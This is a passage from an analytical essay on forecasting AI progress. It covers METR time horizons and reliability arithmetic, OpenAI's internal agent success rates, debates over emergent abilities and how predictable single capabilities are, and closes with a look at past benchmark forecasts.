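The ratio depends on the slope of METR's fitted curve. With the average slope of 0.6 from the original tasks, the same formula gives the longest task an AI could handle at any required success rate. The last column assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

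| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | all of it | 16 hours |
| 80% | one fifth | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | one thirtieth | 32 minutes |
| 99% | one two-hundredth | 5 minutes |

The bottom two rows are guesses about the shape of the curve. A handful of faulty tasks in METR's suite would make it impossible to tell whether an AI succeeds 95% or 99% of the time on easy tasks. Marcus is right that nobody has good data at those success rates.

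Reliability matters because jobs consist of many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. The chance that it gets the whole job right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With fifty steps, the chance is about 8%.

Both assumptions can fail. If the AI corrects four out of five of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it finishes the ten-step job correctly 90% of the time. Errors can also cluster, with none in one job and five in another, so that more jobs come out right than the formula predicts.

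METR's results suggest that the simple chain, in which every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal error, describes tasks poorly. If it were accurate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In METR's results it is between a quarter and an eleventh, because a task's length is only part of what makes it hard.

The same arithmetic also supports the believers' case. An AI that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a job of about 13 steps. If its error rate per step halves, it has an even chance of finishing one of about 27. Modest, steady gains in reliability can therefore repeatedly double the length of job it can handle.

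How much reliability someone needs depends on how easily they can check the AI's work. A programmer who can run a test in ten seconds may be happy with an AI that succeeds half the time, but a hospital can't use one that way. Requiring more reliability mainly shortens the tasks that AI can handle at a given date. Marcus himself says that METR's 80% chart has "the same general shape", and Kwa and colleagues found that task length doubled in nearly the same time at 50% and 80% success.

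### METR's checks on its own trend

METR has tested several times whether its trend holds for less tidy work. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", with one point for each of 16 features that make real work difficult, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or a need to coordinate in real time. The AI systems did worse on messier tasks than expected from the tasks' length. But they improved about as fast on the messier half as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau.

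That is somewhat reassuring about the rate, but the comparison was only between tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones. The average task scored about 3 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

METR's second check, reported in August 2025, looked at the quality of an AI agent's code. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 jobs from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of them, but METR judged none of it ready to merge. Code that worked still lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or was badly formatted. METR estimated that a programmer would need 20 to 30 minutes to make a working solution acceptable. The agent would still save time on a job of an hour or more, but the automatic score overstates its success.

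A larger follow-up used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software. METR asked maintainers of some of those projects to review AI-written code that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected about half of it. They also rejected some human-written code that the projects had accepted, but METR adjusted for this. The result shows how misleading a test score can be, though the models might have done better if they could have responded to reviewers' comments, as human contributors do.

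The maintainers' approval rate also seemed to rise more slowly than the benchmark score, though METR considered this only suggestive. The difference is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that a benchmark can exaggerate how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

In November 2026, for METR's third check, Kinniment and colleagues updated the time-horizon chart with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on the tasks that a program can score. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

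Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

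The models had improved at designing tests, though. METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", and those of a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". Yet none of the designs was useful, and the most likely explanation is that a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to run. A few verbal grades can show that AI got better, but not whether its ability doubled in four months or in twelve. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

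Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models that scored highest on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. That standard is demanding, and a single round of results can't show whether models are improving at this work.

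AI's ability also varies widely between fields. In 2025, METR converted results from nine other benchmarks into time horizons. On tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. So in a field where AI is much weaker, it may be improving just as fast as elsewhere or more slowly, and only repeated measurements can show which.

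### Inside OpenAI and Google

The best repeated measurements of real work come from OpenAI. Its researchers give AI agents jobs throughout the day, and the company estimates how long each job would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated in November, gives these success rates.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
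| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These results depend on what counts as success. OpenAI presents the November figures as work that agents did on their own. In its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

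Success rates vary widely by kind of work. The rates in this table for technical questions and for building environments come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
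| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks such data refute the well-known charts. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published similar figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He had already raised the OpenAI number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For comparison, he converts the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, using the pattern in METR's data that about five points correspond to one doubling. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the real figures.

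Some of this gap may come from a difference in units, because METR counts the hours a newcomer would need and OpenAI may count the hours an insider would need. If so, the 5- to 18-fold difference between newcomers and insiders would explain much of the 33-fold gap and leave a factor of roughly 2 to 7. Naam, who knows about this difference, writes that people had expected a gap of up to tenfold and objects that the real one is much larger. Messier instructions and higher standards could easily account for the remaining factor.

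Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Google's data cover a single period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. If he is right, benchmark trends overstate the pace of progress at the work that is supposed to speed up AI development.

But OpenAI's own table seems to show rapid progress. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. Without fitting a curve, we can infer that the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in those seven months.

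Both readings can be correct, because they describe different parts of the same curve. The calculation below uses METR's logistic formula to show roughly how. It treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, and fits one curve to the March figures and another to the October figures.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
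| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve became flatter, so the length at which they succeed 80% of the time barely moved. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he made adjustments that this calculation leaves out. The 80% figures are fragile because they are extrapolated from tasks of two hours or more down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's 35% had been 33%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes.

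The curve may be flatter because some requests fail however long the task is, since the instructions are unclear or a tool breaks. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Better models would then raise the 80% horizon only slowly until people wrote clearer requests or fixed the tools. Naam tried to correct for these failures and still found slow growth, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

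Slow growth in the 80% horizon matters because people who can't rely on an agent have to check everything it does. Yet in a survey, OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. Surveys of this kind have a poor record, as METR's developer trial showed. Still, an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is evidently of some use to people who know how to supervise it.

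A bigger problem for both readings is that, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. They almost certainly did, because the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

The effect could be large. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of jobs that involve writing code to run models, and never improve. If monitoring rises from a tenth of the delegated work to half, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52%. These invented numbers would produce almost the whole increase OpenAI reports for two-to-four-hour tasks. The bias could also run the other way, because people tend to give a better assistant harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could check by giving each new model the same sample of jobs from March.

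### When a gap changes the forecast

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses a chart of Naam's to answer a critic who argued that extrapolating METR's horizons and the ECI leads to very short timelines. Whether this answer works depends on how the gap changes over time.

If real work always trails the benchmarks by a factor of 33, it is about five doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach each milestone in real work about 20 months after reaching it on the benchmark. Naam grants that under exponential growth even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. A constant gap of this size would undermine a forecast that AI will transform work next spring, but it would hardly affect a forecast for 2035.

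If the gap keeps widening, the benchmark stops being a guide to real work. The table starts from the October estimates for OpenAI and shows how long it would be before agents could handle a 167-hour job, which is a month of full-time work for someone who knows the project.

| Doubling time on real work | At 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
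| 12 months | 6.2 years | 9.3 years |
| 19 months | 9.9 years | 14.7 years |

The assumed doubling time matters far more than Naam's 33-fold gap in level. Someone who accepts the low starting point but expects a doubling every four months still predicts that AI will do month-long jobs with 80% reliability before the end of 2029. Someone who thinks the 80% horizon will keep doubling only every 19 months predicts this for about 2041.

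At 50% success, the gap between METR's new tasks and OpenAI's real work has probably widened only a little. The doubling time is five months on OpenAI's real work, somewhat longer than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. Over seven months, that difference would widen the gap by a factor of about 1.5. With only two data points and a changing mix of tasks, the gap could easily not have widened at all.

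At 80% success, the case for a widening gap is stronger. OpenAI reports that its models gained 16.4 index points of capability a year. By the five-point rule, their 80% horizon should have doubled about every 3.7 months, but it grew far more slowly. The gap would have widened almost threefold between March and October. This is evidence for the skeptics, and believers who quote only METR's 50% chart should take it seriously. But it covers seven months at one company, in the part of the curve where the estimate is weakest. Failures caused by a broken tool or a vague request also lower the measured horizon there as much as failures caused by a lack of ability.

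## Why are sudden gains in capability hard to forecast?

METR's time horizon and the ECI both draw on many tasks and have risen fairly smoothly, but progress on a single task can be abrupt. AI can fail at a task in one release after another and then, within months, succeed almost every time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, describes the same contrast during training, when a model's average error falls gradually while its performance on many individual tasks changes abruptly.

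Even with an excellent capability index, a forecaster can't predict when AI will be able to do a particular part of an accountant's job.

### From failure to success within months

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games whose rules players must discover, are a recent example of a capability jump. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the highest-scoring leading AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The foundation uses the 62.7% figure, which comes from its standard test software, for comparison with other models' scores.

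Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose more slowly but by more. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch AI published a revision that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and had 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. These corrections explain little of the rise. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been about 9% on the remaining problems.

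The third case is from computer security. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network, though only in some attempts. But Todd cites outside estimates that put the model at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, which is close to the existing trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model represented about six months' progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

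People who design benchmarks contribute to these jumps by choosing tasks just beyond the reach of the best systems, because a test that models already pass is uninformative. Scores on every new benchmark therefore start near zero, so any large change must be an increase. Anyone who follows AI through its newest benchmarks will see more jumps than someone who follows a fixed list of ordinary tasks.

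### Steady ability and a steep success curve

Even steady progress can produce a jump on a single task. In the statistical models behind METR's horizon and the ECI, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve, which is steep only in the middle.

Suppose an AI's ability rises by the same amount every three months, enough to multiply its odds of success on any task by seven. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The table shows its progress on three invented tasks.

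| Task | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 87.5% | 98% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| Medium | 2% | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 98% |
| Hard | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

The average score rises steadily, by 16 or 17 points every quarter, but the medium task goes from 12.5% to 87.5% in six months, and the hard task looks out of reach for half a year. Different tasks improve fastest at different times, so the average hides their individual jumps.

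The scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit this pattern surprisingly well. If each score is treated as a success rate, 0.5% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 200, 30% to odds of 1 to 2.3, and 62.7% to odds of 1.7 to 1. The odds grew about threefold a month from March to July, and slightly less than threefold a month from July to September. The apparently sudden leap may have been growth at a nearly constant rate. This calculation is rough because it uses only three scores from two companies' models, and the benchmark's score isn't strictly a success rate.

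Nobody could have used this regularity in March, because a growth rate can't be estimated from a single score near zero. If the odds doubled each month, the score would reach about 16% by early September. If they tripled, it would reach 63%, and if they quadrupled, 89%. The March score was equally consistent with all three growth rates.

An index is also a weak forecast because the same gain in general ability changes performance more on some tasks than on others. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on exams designed for people.

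| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for American lawyers | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| Semifinal of the US biology olympiad, 2020 | 43 of 150 | 87 of 150 |
| Advanced Placement (AP) Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 260 | 392 |

Someone who knew only that GPT-4 would be a large improvement could not have guessed that its calculus score would jump while its English literature score stayed the same. How sudden a gain looks also depends on the units. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored 40% more points than GPT-3.5, but this moved it from about the 10th percentile of human candidates to about the 90th, because so many people score in between. Newspapers reported the result as a percentile, the unit that makes it look most abrupt. On Codeforces, the rating rose by half, yet both models stayed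 below the 5th percentile.

### When every token has to be right

Scoring rules can make a success curve even steeper. Suppose an AI has to write a ten-digit number, each digit is one token, and the grader accepts only a perfect answer. If the AI's errors are independent and it gets each token right with probability p, it gets all ten right with probability p^10, as with the ten-step job in the previous section.

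| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

As accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the share of perfect answers rises from 11% to 60%. The same 15-point gain from 50% to 65% would be hard to notice, because perfect answers would still be rare. The right-hand column, which describes the same answers, falls at an even pace.

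Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 such questions, an AI with 60% accuracy per token is more likely than not to score zero. A researcher would probably write that it "cannot do the task", even though it already gets most of each answer right.

Long chains of actions, such as an attack on a computer network, work in the same way. When an AI becomes somewhat more reliable at each step, an observer who counts only completed attacks, rather than completed steps, sees a new ability appear.

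### Are emergent abilities a mirage?

Researchers have argued about these effects since 2022, mostly over what they call emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models' scores on an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models on the same test rose only at 10^23 FLOP, about five times as much. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing.

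Many readers took this as evidence that nobody could forecast what larger models would do. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharpness came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. Their explanation uses the arithmetic of the previous table. Scaling laws imply that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability of a correct token is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too. But a score that requires L correct tokens in a row rises roughly as the L-th power of that probability, which looks abrupt when L is large.

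"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains can result from how performance is measured. It examined GPT-3 models on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong digits instead of the number of perfect answers, they showed steady improvement with model size. When the strict score was kept but many more questions were asked, even the smallest models did better than chance.

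Schaeffer and colleagues examined the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. That figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks already used those rules. More persuasively, when they rescored LaMDA's answers on tasks where its performance had seemed to jump, using a continuous score that accounts for the probability the model gave each option, the jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough score.

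Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They conceded that scoring by exact match could hide steady gains, and found that loss on six of their emergent tasks was already improving while the models' scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that this did not let anyone predict when the scores would rise sharply.

Later experiments found thresholds that remain even when the score gives partial credit. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, performance improved smoothly from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two exams and two sets of mathematics word problems in English and Chinese, models of every size performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began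 to improve. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer on the two exams. Their other continuous measure, the Brier score, improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at the task.

Forecasters can predict loss well, but if a capability appears only below a certain loss, they can't locate that threshold from models still above it. Small errors in placing the threshold also lead to large errors in timing. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.2 takes about 2.4 times as much compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a forecaster who misplaces the threshold by 0.1 is wrong by almost eight months. The threshold of 2.2 also applies only to the text and tokenization used to measure it.

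Chance also plays a role, at least in small models. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten versions of each size that differed in the random numbers training started from. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Among the smaller models, some versions learned it abruptly, at widely varying points in training, and others never did. All ten versions of each of the two largest sizes learned it, and on average larger models learned it sooner.

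Baherwani and colleagues also found that the ability appeared when several of the models' attention heads learned to attend to the right tokens. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier tokens a language model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into a version saved just before the jump, that version could do most of the task. The jump is hard to explain as an artefact of scoring, because something in the model changed quickly. An earlier study, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), likewise found that models trained on addition from different random starts fell into separate clusters even under a continuous score.

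These models are tiny by current standards, and the randomness in any one ability faded as the models got larger. Leading developers might still see it in abilities that their newest model can only just learn, but they can't train the largest models ten times to check.

Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that many published jumps came from harsh scoring, but their work doesn't seem to show that all of them did. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that the work doesn't fully dispel the notion of emergence. A more practical objection matters at least as much for forecasting. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, note that the outcome people care about is often all-or-nothing. A bank account number with one wrong digit is useless, and a program that almost compiles doesn't run. An underlying measure that changes smoothly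 helps only if somebody has found it and knows how it translates into that outcome.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. Its answer is marked correct if the other 60% is split evenly among the wrong options, but incorrect if one of them gets 45%. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how the model spreads probability among the wrong options as well as how much it gives the right one.

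### New methods and new tools

Scores can jump while the underlying ability follows a known trend, but developers can also change the trend by training models differently. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's skill at exams seemed to come mainly from pre-training, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training, had no significant effect on it. Someone who generalized from this would have expected little from reinforcement learning. Within two years, OpenAI had used a different kind of reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason step by step, and mathematics scores rose steeply.

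Even in hindsight, the cause of that jump is hard to identify. Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months, developers made more use of reinforcement learning, gave models more compute to answer each question, and had them write out their reasoning. A forecaster in early 2024 would have needed to foresee both this combination of changes and when it would happen.

A sudden gain can cause a forecasting method that otherwise works to fail. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges compared answers from pairs of models on benchmarks that were already too easy, looking for signs of ability that the scores no longer showed. With older models as reference points, these comparisons could predict the abilities of models released about half a year later. But they underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models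 of early 2025, which improved much more sharply than the reference models had.

Companies may also keep the causes of a jump secret. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research and withheld the details. Todd thinks the model's lead over the trend was most likely either a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was roughly five times as large. If compute was the cause, outsiders would have had to predict a company's private decision about how large a model to build, and the next release may not bring a similar gain.

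Changes to the software around a model can also produce sudden gains. This software, which developers call scaffolding or a harness, gives the model tools, keeps notes for it, breaks up long tasks and feeds results back to it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Plotted without noting the change in software, those scores would look like a month or two of very rapid progress, even though the model was the same.

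Simple changes of this kind have made a large difference before. According to Du and colleagues, people considered mathematics word problems out of reach for language models until researchers began prompting the models to write out intermediate steps. But in Wei and colleagues' examples, this technique beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with around 10^23 FLOP or more. Training models to follow instructions had a similar history. In one study, it worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved that of a model with 68 billion, though other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design. A developer who tried either technique on a small model would reasonably have abandoned it.

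A model's abilities at release are also a poor guide to what people will do with it later, because the tools around it keep improving. In an Anthropic survey that Todd describes, one of 18 researchers thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding. These opinions are weak evidence about Mythos, and Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall after discussion. But they show that people who work with a model every day can be unsure what it could do with better software.

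### How well can developers predict single abilities?

OpenAI made the best-known attempt while it was training GPT-4. It wanted to predict the share of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve on HumanEval, a benchmark of short coding exercises, using only models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. It fitted this curve:

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

- The pass rate is how often a model solves a given problem, and the average is over problems.
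- C is training compute.
- α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models.

OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training finished. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third-easiest group, where its prediction was very accurate. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

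This was a success, and evidence against the view that individual abilities are unpredictable in principle. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because it could use only those that the smaller models sometimes solved. The method therefore works for abilities that are already visible in weak form, which are rarely the ones that surprise people. OpenAI also described a task on which its models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend, and admitted that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

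Testing a model many times on the same problem can reveal weak abilities sooner. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) did this with small models and recorded how often they passed. The table shows the results for two HumanEval problems.

| Model size (parameters) | Easier problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.4% | 0 |
| 100 million | 5% | 0 |
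| 200 million | 35% | 0 |
| 500 million | 36% | 0.06% |
| 900 million | 57% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 80% | 0.81% |

The harder problem would almost certainly have looked equally impossible for all six models if each had tried it only once, but with thousands of attempts per model, the success rate shows a clear upward trend across the three largest. Running this many attempts requires an automatic way to check answers. It also doesn't help with the three smallest models, which never succeeded, so their results can't be used to predict when success will begin.

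Snell and colleagues tried to predict abilities before any sign of them appeared. They took models that were still guessing on a benchmark and fine-tuned them, which means giving them some extra training on that kind of task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than models that had seen only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved that point further. They described performance with a line that stays flat and then bends:

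performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

- L is the model's pre-training loss.
- E is the loss at which the ability emerges.
- B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises after that.

The researchers measured how E moved as they reduced the amount of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to a model with no fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, the predictions came within 0.1 of the true value of E, and in some cases they worked for models with up to four times as much training compute. At the pace the largest training runs grew until 2025, a fourfold increase gives a year's notice or slightly less. By the earlier calculation, an error of 0.1 in the loss could cancel most of that notice. Researchers also already knew that larger models succeed on these benchmarks. A harder test would be to publish predictions for tasks that no model can do yet, including some that later models still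 can't do.

Predicting performance on individual tasks is still not routine. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported fairly reliable scaling. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, were too noisy to interpret, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Seemingly harmless details also affected the results. On a test of common sense, two research teams that trained models on the same collection of web text got differently shaped curves, one smooth and the other going up and down.

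Many of those 28 failures don't involve jumps, and some may be faults of the experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in a follow-up, *Small-Scale Experiments*, that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step. They saw no reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one from models as small as 4 million parameters. That result is about loss, and they still describe the record on task performance as mixed, with better scoring reducing the irregularity but not removing it. They rely on a finding that models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be.

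The most optimistic recent claim comes from *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which reports forecasts of when a language model will form induction heads, attention heads that help it continue a repeated pattern. The forecasts rely on a warning sign inside the model during training. The researchers publicly committed to their method before collecting the data, which is better practice than is usual in this field. However, scientists had already studied induction heads for years and knew what to look for, whereas nobody has an equivalent warning sign for a model's ability to run a business or prove a new kind of theorem.

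Forecasters have difficulty even converting one broad measure into another. Before METR published its result for Mythos Preview, Todd used the model's score on Anthropic's index to estimate a time horizon of around 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR's figures for an early version were 17.4 hours and about 4 hours. The comparison at 50% means little, because METR's tasks can't measure horizons that long. The estimate at 80% was off by about half a doubling, which is good for such a rough method. Nobody could forecast the network attack as accurately, because no earlier model had completed it.

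### What today's failure is worth as evidence

Skeptics often support a forecast with a task that AI can't do. Wei and colleagues describe one such task, a benchmark called Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be the model's basic design, since it reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model that reads in both. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, then beat chance without that change. GPT-3's developers had a sensible theory and knew their model better than anybody, but they had proposed a new design when a larger scale was enough.

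A score of zero is particularly uninformative because very different success rates can produce it. Each rate in this table would usually or quite often give a score of zero on a test of 50 problems. The other columns show how long AI would take to reach a 50% success rate if its odds of success grew at roughly the pace seen on ARC-AGI-3 (threefold a month) or FrontierMath Tier 4 (about 1.6-fold a month).

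| True success rate today | At the pace of ARC-AGI-3 | At the pace of FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.1% | 6 months | 15 months |
| One in a million | 13 months | 29 months |

The same score of zero could therefore come four months before success or more than two years before it. It could also last indefinitely, because the odds of success may not be growing at all. Both growth rates come from benchmarks that models mastered unusually quickly, so they are poor defaults for an arbitrary task.

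Believers can also misuse these cases. Lists of tasks that AI suddenly mastered leave out the ones it didn't. GPT-4 gained nothing on the English literature exam, and in 2022 even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on dozens of BIG-Bench tasks. To estimate how often a failure disappears within a year, someone would have to write down a varied set of failures in advance and retest them all later, including those that nobody found interesting enough to turn into a benchmark.

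A believer who trusts the ECI can reasonably expect AI to gain many new abilities in the next two years. The index doesn't show whether those will include managing a project, reviewing a contract or fixing a boiler, so predicting when AI will do any one of them requires evidence about that task. A skeptic can strengthen the case that a failure will last by showing that partial credit isn't rising, that thousands of attempts produce no successes, and that fine-tuning or better scaffolding doesn't help. If all of these hold for several generations of models, the failure is much stronger evidence about next year than a zero on a new benchmark.

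## How have the forecasts of each side turned out?

The target dates of some predictions about AI have now passed, and people on each side keep lists of the other side's worst ones. To judge them all by the same standard, we need to know what each forecaster claimed, by what date, on what measure, and whether the claim was a probability or a flat statement. Many of the best-known predictions leave out at least one of these.

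A flat statement turns out right or wrong. A probability is only better or worse, and a common way to grade it is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 1, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

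### Tests that AI passed early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. The table compares their median forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
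| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something V2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

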